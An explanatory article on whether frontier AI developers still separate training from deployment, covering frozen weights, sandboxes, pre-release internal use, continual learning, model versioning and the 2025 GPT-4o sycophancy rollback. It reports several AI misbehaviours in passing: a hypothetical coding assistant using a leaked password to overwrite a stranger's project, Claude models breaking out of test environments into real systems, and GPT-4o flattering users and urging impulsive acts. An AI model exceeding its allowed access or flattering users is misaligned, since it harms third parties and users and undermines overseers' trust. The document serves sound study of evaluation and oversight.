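# How clean the boundary between training and deployment remains at frontier AI developers

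## What the boundary between training and deployment is

Companies that build large AI models usually describe the work as two phases. In training, the company builds the model by adjusting it on enormous amounts of text and then on practice tasks. In deployment, people use the model to answer questions, write software or operate a computer for them. Between the two, the company stops adjusting the model, tests it and decides whether to release it. Much of AI safety practice depends on that pause, because it is when government institutes run their tests and companies write up the risks.

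Researchers now disagree about whether training and deployment are still separate at the frontier developers, the handful of companies with the most capable models. Some hold that the two have merged. Others reply that a released model is still fixed and that exceptions are rare. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because the word "boundary" covers several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

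### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. The adjustable numbers inside it, its **weights**, determine how it responds, and slightly changing enough of them changes its answer to the same question. Pretraining sets most of them. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the word that came next more probable. After trillions of steps, the model is very good at continuing text but not much use for anything else. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a set of explainers for beginners, shows this by giving two versions of one small model the line "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The version that has only been pretrained continues the text, while the version with further training replies to the person.

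This further training, called post-training, relies heavily on **reinforcement learning** (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it toward behavior that scores well. Suppose the task is to repair a bug, and an attempt scores 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The model makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and three pass. The average score is 0.375, so each passing attempt is 0.625 above average and each failing one is 0.375 below. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. This is the core of group relative policy optimization, a common method that also divides the differences by the spread of the scores.

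The tasks, tools and scoring a model practices with make up its **RL environment**. For the bug repair, these are the broken program, a command line and the tests that produce the score. Models also learn from unintended features of the environment. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organizer, summarizes a talk in which a speaker named Feng described a training run where network trouble made about 10% of the model's tool calls fail. This unintentionally penalized longer attempts, because if failures are independent, an attempt with ten calls avoids them only about 35% of the time.

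Developers usually run such practice in a **sandbox**, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. For example, a model can delete every file in a sealed virtual machine without destroying anything people need.

During training, the company saves **checkpoints**, copies of the weights at one moment. Anthropic calls them "snapshots" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the report on training, tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Unless the card notes otherwise, its test results come from the final snapshots. From then on the company has a **frozen model**, one whose weights do not change while people use it, however many questions it answers. UT Austin's *How models are made*, a set of teaching slides, lists among common misunderstandings the belief that a good prompt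 teaches the model something it will remember next session.

**Release** follows the tests and makes the model available to people outside the company that built it. A release can be limited to certain users. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to anyone, while only vetted users can access Mythos directly. **Internal use** is real work that a model does inside the company that built it, such as repairing the company's payroll software, whether or not the model is ever released. "Deployment" is the least precise of these terms, because it often means release but developers also speak of "internal deployment".

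Users rarely interact with a model's weights alone. The model usually runs inside a **harness**, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and checks. A harness can improve a model's performance without any change to the weights. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that earlier Claude models had needed a complex harness to play Pokémon, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished one of the games from raw screenshots. A harness can also let a model keep notes. Fable 5 got better at the card game Slay the Spire when it had a set of files to write in, and it improved three times as much as the older Claude Opus 4.8 did with the same files.

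Two more terms cover change after release. **Online learning** repeatedly updates a model's weights from its live use in a rapid cycle, for example by retraining a coding assistant every few hours on which suggestions users kept. **Continual learning** is broader and covers any lasting adaptation to experience after release, whether through weights or stored memory. An assistant that keeps a file on a customer's coding style would count, though some writers reserve the term for changes to weights.

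### Four claims inside one boundary

The idea that the boundary consists of several separable properties goes back to Erik Jenner's *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* (2022), a short post on an AI safety forum. Jenner listed the ways the two phases usually differ and gave exceptions to each, some that already existed and others that he expected.

| Property | Usually, in training | Usually, in deployment | Exception |
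|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | change constantly | often stay fixed | a developer keeps fine-tuning a model that is already in service |
| Mistakes | cost little; everyone expects them | can cost a lot | RL with an expensive robot that can break |
| Contact with the world | sandboxed | real | WebGPT, a model that browsed the web during training |
| Importance of the outputs | nothing depends on them | people rely on them | a model becomes useful before its training ends |
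| Inputs | fixed, or changing in known ways | may differ from training and drift | an improving model reaches situations it could not reach before |

The rows for contact and importance are, strictly, the two reasons Jenner gave for the low stakes of mistakes. In 2022 Jenner still thought the two-phase picture was "usually a pretty good approximation", but expected the exceptions to grow. Jenner advised people who argue about "training" and "deployment" to name the property they mean.

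One commenter argued that the list needed a test phase, with fixed weights, harmless failures and a sandbox, and that developers should keep the phases sharply separate. Jenner mostly agreed, but saw limits to how powerful a system anyone could sandbox, and wondered whether companies would sandbox even weak systems when training like WebGPT's was so useful. The proposal somewhat supports Jenner's main point, because a test phase combines the fixed weights of deployment with the sandbox of training. So even if developers kept the phases sharply separate, the properties that distinguish training from deployment wouldn't always occur together.

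For the present dispute, four claims do most of the work:

1. **Frozen weights.** The model's weights do not change in use.
2. **Containment.** Training and testing have no effects outside the developer's sandbox.
3. **No early work.** The model does no real work before release.
4. **Same model.** The model that the testers examined is the one people use.

The frozen-weights property is the same as Jenner's. Containment and no early work come from the two reasons that mistakes in training do little harm. They are separate properties here because a company can contain its training completely and still give an unreleased model to its own engineers. No early work is also slightly broader than Jenner's version, which concerned models still in training, because it includes finished models awaiting release.

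The same-model claim is not on Jenner's list. It comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), which describes what a government institute assumes when it tests a model. The institute receives model M, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then deploys M. The report is informative about the product only because the tested model and the deployed model are the same. Jenner's last row, the drift of inputs, is not one of the four claims because it affects how well a test predicts behavior, not where the boundary between training and deployment lies.

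### One coding assistant, four ways to blur the line

All four claims hold in the following case, which adds a timeline to CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant from an example by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The developer pretrains CodeBot over the winter, runs RL on sandboxed repair tasks through March and saves the final checkpoint on April 1. For four weeks, testers check whether it will write malware, whether it can help exploit known security flaws and whether its ordinary code is secure. Nobody uses it for real work during that time. On May 1 the company releases that same checkpoint. Users complain that CodeBot repeats a mistake however often they correct it, as expected of a frozen model. In the autumn the developer uses their feedback to train CodeBot 2, which gets its own tests and release date.

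In this version of the example, the weights change during use. From May 1, the developer scores each suggestion 1 if the user accepts it and 0 if the user rejects it, and every few hours it updates the weights with the same arithmetic it used for the bug repairs. Training was sealed, nobody used CodeBot early, and on the morning of release users had the same model as the testers. By June, they have a different one. The four claims are therefore not fully independent. If weights change in use, the same-model claim soon fails too, and the testers' findings start to become outdated. But the same-model claim can also fail when the weights don't change in use.

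In another version of the example, the weights are frozen again, but the sandbox leaks. In March, a practice task contains a working password to a real code-hosting account because an engineer forgot to remove it. During a high-scoring attempt, more than a month before release, CodeBot uses the password and overwrites a project belonging to someone who has never heard of CodeBot. Such leaks are accidents, but a developer may also open the sandbox on purpose, as with WebGPT, because some skills are hard to practice without access to the real world.

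A third CodeBot never leaves its sandbox in training, but its developer puts it to work early. In mid-March, the developer's engineers take a checkpoint that already seems good and have it rewrite the company's billing system and part of CodeBot's own training code. Even if the tests in April are excellent, any flaw that CodeBot put into the billing system will have been there since March.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A developer can add a check before internal use as well as one before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests (tests of whether the model acts as its developer intends) that can block internal use, followed by a restricted period before the model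 became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

Finally, suppose the only problem is that the testers evaluate a different version of CodeBot from the one the company releases. They receive the April 1 checkpoint, but the company continues RL until April 20 and releases the resulting model. User conversations never change the weights, but the test report describes a version that was never released.

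Milder forms of this are easy to find. OpenAI cautions that the scores it reports for its older models may come from later versions than those it evaluated at launch, so one product name can cover more than one set of results. Anthropic gives outside evaluators different iterations of a model, some with harmlessness training and some without. This makes sense, because a version without safeguards gives a better view of what the model can do. But it means that "the same model" needs a qualifier. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a test of one is only partly a test of the other.

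### What a check at release can protect against

A check at release protects people only from harms that begin after it. If CodeBot overwrote a stranger's project in March, or put a flaw into the billing system, even a perfect test in April came too late. Frozen weights and the same-model claim matter for another reason. When either fails, the harm may well begin after release, but it comes from a model other than the one the testers examined. Harms that begin before release call for earlier checks or stronger isolation of training and internal use, while a changing model calls for repeated tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that the EU's AI Act, the British approach and American executive orders all assume that one can draw a line between development and deployment, and that regulation concentrates on what comes before the line.

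How much the boundary between training and deployment matters depends on where one thinks the danger lies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), hold that AI's benefits and harms come "primarily from AI deployment" and less from building models. They describe a long process in which someone invents a method, someone else builds a product on it, people adopt the product, and institutions slowly reorganize around it. Each step takes time, which gives people a chance to intervene. They would also put the main defenses against misuse downstream of the model, because the model often lacks the context that makes an act harmful. A model drafting a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a phishing attack, but a mail filter at the receiving end has a decent chance of catching the attack. In their follow-up, *A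 guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they drop the word "primarily" and write that benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

By "deployment" Narayanan and Kapoor seem to mean use in general, not just public release. On that reading, the engineers who had CodeBot rewrite the billing system in March were already deploying it, so early internal use does not refute their view. But the view relies on people having time to respond, and outsiders have less of it because they cannot respond to a use they have not heard about. Failures of containment are harder to reconcile with the view. When a model damages a stranger's project in the middle of training, the harm arose in development under any definition of deployment, and the best defense of the 2025 essay is that such harms are small compared with those of mass use. Jenner doubted in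 2022 that this would stay true, because more capable models can come up with plans they did not consider before, and Jenner expected much of that change to happen during training.

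## The case that the boundary has dissolved

People who say the boundary has dissolved do not deny that companies still train a model first and release it later. Their point is that release no longer marks the moment when a finished and tested model first affects the world. No single author sets out the whole case, but assembled from several of them it runs as follows:

1. The boundary consists of several properties: frozen weights, containment, no early work, and the same model in testing and in use.
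2. Each of them now fails somewhere in current practice.
3. The failures are spreading, especially among the most capable agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools.
4. So no single moment remains at which risk begins.

Few people would dispute the first premise, since the CodeBot examples show that one property can fail while the others hold. The second and third premises depend on evidence, and the conclusion may be stronger than they support.

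### Exceptions in practice

The case began as a forecast. In *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, Jenner accepted in 2022 that the two-phase picture needed only minor caveats, but predicted what would undermine it. He expected developers to start using models before training ended, at least internally and especially if training runs were long, once the models were useful. He also expected models to have more contact with the real world during training, and thought that securely sandboxing a powerful system during training was "probably infeasible", even for a developer who wanted to.

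Four years later, all four properties have counterexamples. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, updates its code-completion model from users' reactions several times a day, so any test of that model is soon out of date. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Its engineers also used Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for software migrations before the models' release.

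The migrations support Jenner's prediction about early work, at least for finished models awaiting release. The prediction about sandboxing is harder to judge, because a break-in shows that one sandbox failed but not whether a better one would have held. A commenter on Jenner's post suggested training models on a copy of the web on an isolated network, with simulated versions of the services behind the websites. If that worked well enough, developers would have less reason to let models access the real web during training.

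"Each property fails somewhere" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. If four companies each violated a different one of the four properties, every property would have a counterexample, but every company would still respect the other three. The real cases are somewhat like this. Cursor's model changes in use, but it completes code and is not a frontier agent. The Claude models did real work early and escaped their test environment, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes Claude as learning nothing from its conversations with users.

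Nor does "somewhere" mean "usually". On weights, even writers who expect or want change describe it as rare:

- Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, write that Cursor's practice "differs starkly" from that of most language model providers, which train on static datasets and release new models every few months.
- *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes current language models as "largely static" and gives catastrophic forgetting as the reason: a network that learns new tasks often gets worse at old ones.
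- An article in Lawfare from early 2026 reports that researchers had yet to make continual learning robust enough for large language models.

In a January 2026 post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that continual learning "dissolves the boundary between training and deployment", but it is describing what would happen if frontier models learned this way. It considers continual learning at scale "pretty far" off by the standards of AI.

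### Changing systems and changing models

The best evidence that the failures are spreading concerns whether a model's answers stay consistent across users and over time, rather than its weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues start from the standard picture, in which a model carries nothing over from one interaction to the next. In that picture, each possible answer to a given question has the same probability for every user on every day. They call this temporal and user invariance, and they write that it is "rapidly eroding".

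They also define it precisely. Let *z* be the internal state of a system after a certain number of turns and sessions. The system draws its answer to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* never changes, so the distribution varies only with *x*. In a system that learns from experience, *z* changes with each interaction and can include earlier messages, stored memories and the weights. Suppose two customers ask CodeBot the same question, and one of them has spent a month telling it to avoid a certain library. If CodeBot keeps notes, the two may well get different answers from identical weights.

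Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish between what a system retains only for the current conversation, what it saves in an external store that persists, and what it learns by changing its weights. Widely used products already do the first two, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changing the weights in response to use as "active research". Their evidence of erosion is therefore mostly about longer conversations and memory features. They also exclude new versions released by the developer, so a faster release schedule would not count as erosion in their sense.

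This definition of "frozen" is stricter than the usual one. It excludes any system whose answers depend on the user's previous message, even if the weights never change. By that standard, chatbots stopped being frozen as soon as they could hold a conversation, so part of the boundary's erosion is old. More recently, adaptation has begun to last from one session to the next and can build up over months.

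So the third premise is well supported for whole systems, meaning a model together with its harness and memory, and poorly supported for the models inside them. Citing memory features as proof that models no longer stop training confuses the two. Still, defenders of the premise can reasonably answer that people use whole systems. *Context Scaling* (2026), a paper on systems that accumulate context, lists ways that behavior can go wrong after a checkpoint has passed its safety tests, even if the weights stay fixed. For example, instructions planted in a document can enter the model's context, and a corrupted memory can spread errors from one session to the next. Those errors harm a company using the assistant just as much as if the weights had changed.

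But the remedy may depend on whether stored information or weights changed. *Context Scaling* recommends that developers be able to undo changes to both, and that auditors be able to check the two separately. That advice relies on still being able to distinguish the model from the rest of the system.

### Why some researchers want training to continue

Some researchers think the boundary should be removed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi call the usual practice "train-then-fix" and give AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, as one of many examples. They note that a program that already plays a solved game like checkers perfectly gains nothing from further learning. Most real settings, they argue, are too complicated to master in this way, and they keep changing as the world shifts on its own, the system's actions alter it, people revise their goals, and situations arise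 that nobody saw in training. If the system also keeps receiving a trustworthy score after release, the best possible learner would never stop learning from it. They call this combination of a complicated, changing setting and a trustworthy score "measurable deployment".

For example, in 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learned from live results which driver to send to each rider. A good policy is hard to work out in advance because each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches available next. Lyft reported that the system added more than $30 million in annual revenue.

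However, a chatbot user's satisfaction is a less clear sign of success than a completed ride. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of users who object when a coding assistant refuses a request. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less, including when it shouldn't. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases with a trustworthy score, which may exclude much of what general-purpose assistants do.

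They also answer the objection that a fixed system is safer because people can test it thoroughly. They reply that a fixed system either gets worse as the world changes or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This is convincing for a robot arm whose joints wear out, but less so for a model's refusal to help build a weapon, which does not wear out in the same way and which further learning could erase.

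Another objection is that companies already adapt their models by retraining them periodically. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can be a form of continual learning, but they want the system itself to decide when and how to update. This difference matters for safety because a person who decides when to update a model can also decide to test it first.

The paper is evidence against the claim that the boundary has already gone. It criticizes many systems with reliable feedback because they "still default to fixed policies", and there would be no need to argue for a change that everyone had already made. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also advocates feeding experience from real use back into models, and describes training on data prepared in advance as the prevailing approach.

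*Sleep-Time Training* (2026) describes a method for updating a personal assistant's weights on the day's interactions while its user is away. On models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the method beat alternatives that only stored memories. But the user was synthetic, the services were simulated and the test covered only four days. The result makes it more plausible that a product could learn from use, but it doesn't show that any frontier developer offers one that does.

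### Forecasts of a model that never finishes training

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) imagines a fictional frontier developer, OpenBrain, that no longer treats any checkpoint as final. In the part set in late 2025, it already calls "finishes training" a "bit of a misnomer", because developers frequently replace models with versions that have had more training or partial retraining to fix weaknesses.

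The entry for January 2027 is titled "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". OpenBrain trains its model Agent-2 almost continuously with RL on a growing collection of games, coding problems and research tasks. Every day it installs new weights, trained further on data that the previous day's version generated. If testers spent four weeks on one version, as they did with CodeBot, OpenBrain would replace the weights 28 times before they finished.

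This process doesn't depend on customers. Agent-2 learns mainly from practice tasks and generated data, so this is not online learning, but the same-model property would still fail. Each day's version is still a checkpoint that OpenBrain could save and examine, so its testers would have a fixed version to test but too little time to test it.

AI 2027 presents all this as a best guess. It describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and says progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. As of December 2026, nobody can check the January 2027 entry against events, and it is not evidence about what developers do now.

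Ilya Sutskever, who leads the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), described a similar future to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He pointed out that people know relatively little when they start a job and rely on learning as they go. He suggested that a superintelligent system might likewise resemble an eager, brilliant 15-year-old who still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error, "a process, as opposed to you dropping the finished thing". Sutskever is trying to build such a system, and he introduced this proposal as something one could imagine.

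### When risk begins

The conclusion that risk has no single starting point does not depend on these forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued for something close to it in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. The dangers it lists before release include thieves stealing the weights, employees secretly misusing a model, and a model pursuing unintended goals during internal use or even during training. All of these could happen with a model whose weights never change after release. Theft remains a danger for as long as the company holds the weights without strong security, even if nobody is using the model.

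This supports the claim that no single moment separates training from deployment, but it doesn't show that the boundary has disappeared. CodeBot's weights are worth stealing by the end of winter, the developer's engineers could misuse the model from mid-March, and outside users have it from May 1. The company can put a check before each of these dates. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and it still calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure", though an insufficient one.

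Some safety researchers also distrust separate checks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It criticizes those that justify only the decision to release, arguing that safety should come from careful decisions throughout development. It also objects to a separate safety case for pretraining, because the stages of development affect one another. That is a good reason to connect the checks, so that a flaw found in one informs the next, but not a reason to have fewer of them.

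A less distinct boundary could even make release safer. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed releasing successive checkpoints from one training run. He argued that a series of slightly better models would be a "safety opportunity" compared with infrequent major upgrades (quoted in Willison, 2023). Abilities would grow in smaller steps, so people would have a better chance of noticing problems before the next release. OpenAI could still freeze each checkpoint while people used it, so the proposal would replace one large release with many small ones.

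## The case that the boundary still holds

People who think the boundary still holds can accept every exception in the previous section. They reply that these are exceptions, and that usual practice at the frontier still fits the two-phase picture. Their case rests on three claims:

- Developers freeze most frontier models at release.
- Models do most of their RL practice in sandboxes.
- Online learning from live users is rare.

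Suppose all three are true. A test report on the released version then stays informative for as long as that version is in service. Most accidents in training damage only things built for practice. Regulators can continue to check models mainly at release, and write special rules for the few products that keep learning.

None of the three claims covers work a model does inside the company before release. Even if all three are correct, CodeBot could still have put a flaw into its developer's billing system in March.

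### Who says so

Fazl Barez makes the clearest statement about weights in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 post. He accepts that companies use feedback to train later versions, as CodeBot's developer did for CodeBot 2, but stresses that training and use stay separate: "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning."

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a December 2025 Lawfare article by law professor Wilf-Townsend, reported that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Even adaptation without weight changes may be more limited than it seems. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that accumulate logs and documents but are often no better after 500 days than after one.

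In late November 2026, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes a newsletter on online education, still gave the usual description of language models as "normally trained and then frozen". He was commenting on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), in which a model repaired a damaged copy of itself by editing its weights. Downes thought people might one day cite the paper as a turning point, which suggests he did not think released models already did this.

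The best evidence on sandboxes comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at frontier labs, smaller labs and startups for the research group Epoch AI. They describe RL environments that imitate Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg financial terminal. Developers often receive these as containers, bundles of software that run separately from the rest of a computer. A website replica costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of the messaging service Slack. The research firm SemiAnalysis also lists Salesforce, Gmail and Discord among the platforms these environments cover.

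Companies probably wouldn't pay these prices if real websites worked just as well for training. RL compares many attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and several interviewees wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model cannot book the same real apartment 128 times, but a developer can reset a copy of Airbnb after each booking. So developers have a reason to train models on copies even if they don't care about safety. But the copies can serve this purpose without being cut off from the internet. One interviewee worried that a model might cheat by looking up a solution, which suggests that some environments are connected to the web.

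The main evidence that online learning is rare comes from Cursor, a company that does it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call Cursor's rapid updates "unusual" compared with what most other providers do. Microsoft researchers give a similar account in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (March 2026), calling the deployed model a "static artifact". Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Since Google was still exploring this, it had presumably not built it into its main products.

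Several of the people cited here want the practice to change, or expect it to. The Microsoft researchers object that companies throw away models' experience from deployment, and Cursor's engineers plan to develop their method further. Barez says the pressure toward continual learning is "immense" and that the habit of evaluating a model once and then deploying it indefinitely is "temporary". Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning may never arrive but warns policymakers not to count on that.

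Researchers who introduce a new method have some incentive to make the old one look universal, and a company may benefit from looking unusual. Barez's statement that frontier models don't learn from their users is more credible, because Barez has an incentive to say the opposite. A warning about continual learning would be more urgent if the models already did so.

### Why developers freeze models

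Reports of current practice are weak evidence of what developers will do next year. The case that the boundary holds is stronger because developers also have several lasting reasons to freeze their models.

Businesses that build software on a model need it to keep behaving the same way. If an insurer uses a model to sort claims and its software expects a one-word answer such as "flood", an update that makes the model chattier could break that software, even if most people preferred the new version. OpenAI said in 2023 that it lets customers stay on a particular version because a new model may improve on most measures and still get worse at some tasks, in a passage quoted in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI still recommends staying on one version for software in production "to ensure consistent behavior", and Anthropic has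 given its customers the same reason.

Customers also need time to switch. On its *Deprecations* page, which covers retiring old models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Customers can use that time to test the replacement. If CodeBot's developer updated its weights every four hours, it would go through about 1,100 versions in six months.

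Freezing a model also keeps its earlier tests useful. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, argue that the main drawback of continual learning in released models is "loss of certification", not computing time. A deployed model accumulates benchmark results, reports from people who tried to make it misbehave, customers' own tests and sometimes an outside approval, all of which apply to one exact file. If the operator teaches the model about a changed policy by any of the usual methods, that creates a different file, and the testing has to start again.

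Liu and colleagues propose a way to avoid much of this burden. Companies often shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. Suppose everything between 2.5 and 3.5 rounds to 3. Training can then move a weight from 3 to 3.3, and rounding it again still gives 3. Liu and colleagues kept each weight within its rounding range during training, so anyone could recover the original file exactly. Released versions of the open models Qwen3 and Gemma still learned 83 to 99% of a collection of facts under this limit.

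The method makes learning reversible but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't keep the old test results valid. The original file is recoverable, but the model people use has changed. In one series of updates, the first alone lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 8.2 points. A developer who could undo every update would still need to test the model again after each one.

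Another reason is that users can't undo the safety training of a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist. Developers would then lose what the post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the "last-mover advantage" of safety measures, which no later training from users can currently override.

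Fixed weights also make faults easier to trace. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model's identifier, but warns that the software around the model, including its safety filters, can change. It tells customers that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, an update to that software is the most likely cause. Anthropic can say this because fixed weights rule out the other obvious cause, a change to the model itself. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that when several learning systems run in parallel, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes".

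Courts would face a similar problem. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it, and may have had no way of noticing it. This gives regulators a good reason to prefer frozen models, but it may not persuade developers. Wilf-Townsend notes that developers may be harder to hold liable once users can change their models, and some developers might welcome that.

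Finally, serving everyone the same weights is cheap because a data center can load them onto a group of chips once and process many people's questions together. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 gigabytes. Separate copies for a million users would take up 13.5 million gigabytes, and the chips could no longer process those users' questions together as efficiently. Developers can personalize a model at lower cost by giving each user a small add-on to shared weights, which according to Transformer needs only as much memory as a short phone video. They could also avoid separate copies by having one shared model learn from everyone, but that model might reveal one customer's secrets to another.

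Most of these reasons concern models that outsiders use. Inside the company that builds a model, nobody needs six months' notice of a change, and engineers may well prefer this morning's checkpoint to last month's. They are also reasons to freeze each version, not to release new versions slowly. A company could release a new frozen model every week and still satisfy them all, as long as it kept the old models available and had time to test the new ones.

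### What "most" and "rare" measure

These incentives make it plausible that freezing is the norm, but the evidence for this is largely testimony. Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's weights to see whether they change from one day to the next. Barez concedes in his post that companies share little about how often they update their models. Barber and Denain describe the market for RL environments as largely closed to outsiders. Anthropic's promise about model identifiers is better evidence than an outsider's impression, because the company knows what it does and its customers rely on the promise.

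Some of these sources are also less independent than they look. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight changes after release as still under research, but they cite Barez's post, and Barez is one of their coauthors. Their agreement with the post is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had looked into the question separately.

Much of the testimony is old for such a fast-moving field. Wilf-Townsend, Barez, Hassabis and Transformer all described the situation in December 2025 or January 2026. Transformer also reported that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Barber and Denain expected RL environments to look quite different within a year. Later evidence still favors the skeptics, at least on weights, because Anthropic's promise covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2.

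"Rare" is also ambiguous, because a practice can be rare among developers and still reach many people. Cursor's code-completion model handles more than 400 million requests a day. If nine other developers had frozen models that each handled 10 million, online learning would occur at one developer in ten but account for about 82% of the requests. That figure would exaggerate the importance of online learning, since Cursor's model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, while a single request to a frontier agent can start hours of work.

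The right measure depends on the purpose. A government institute checking whether its reports on frontier models are still valid should count frontier models, and Cursor's code-completion model barely affects that count. For a programmer who wants to know whether anyone has tested today's version of Cursor's model, it doesn't matter that most other companies freeze theirs.

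## Whether a model's weights change after release

Businesses usually use a frontier model through an **API**, which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. Each request names a model, using either a pinned name, which refers to one checkpoint for as long as the developer offers it, or an alias, which refers to whichever version the developer currently assigns to it. A developer can therefore leave every checkpoint unchanged and still change the model that a customer using an alias gets.

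### What four developers promise

Anthropic promises to keep both the weights and the configuration behind each pinned model name fixed, and it gives any updated version a new name. A name without a date can be either an alias or a pinned version. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is pinned, because Anthropic stopped including dates in pinned names with the 4.6 generation.

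OpenAI went further in 2023. In a passage quoted in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, it promised not to make any change to a pinned version that affected its outputs, which would cover changes to the surrounding software too. But OpenAI also offers aliases, including `chat-latest`, which gives programmers the model that ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced this alias on May 5, 2026 and had updated it five times by November 24, about every six weeks. OpenAI recommends other models for software in production.

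Google makes a weaker commitment about its pinned names, writing that stable models "usually don't change". It moves aliases such as `gemini-flash-latest` to each new release and emails customers two weeks beforehand.

At xAI, even a dated model name can later refer to a different model. Customers could request the July 9, 2025 version of Grok 4 as `grok-4-0709`. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for that name now go to Grok 4.3, set to a low level of reasoning. This keeps customers' software running, but a customer who missed the announcement would get a different model without any error message.

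Outsiders have little means of checking such promises. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose about changes to their models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two listed the versions their aliases currently refer to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. For example, customers can request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated version produced them.

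Developers could identify model versions more reliably. Replicate, a company that runs models for customers, labels each version with a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents. If the contents change, so does the code, so a tester who wrote it down can later check whether the version is the same. A developer with secret weights could publish hashes too, but outsiders would have to trust that it was running the file it had hashed.

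### GPT-4o, a model replaced under its own name

Chatbot apps come with weaker guarantees than APIs. Seven of the developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored had both an app and an API, and none of them disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using. A company can also replace the model in an app and keep the model's name. OpenAI did so on May 28, 2026, when it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant.

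The best-documented replacement is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it a year earlier. For each update, it did new post-training, often combining several changes it had tested separately, and then evaluated the result.

The GPT‑4o update reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, April 27, and late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which it could do because it still had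 the old checkpoint. The restoration took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

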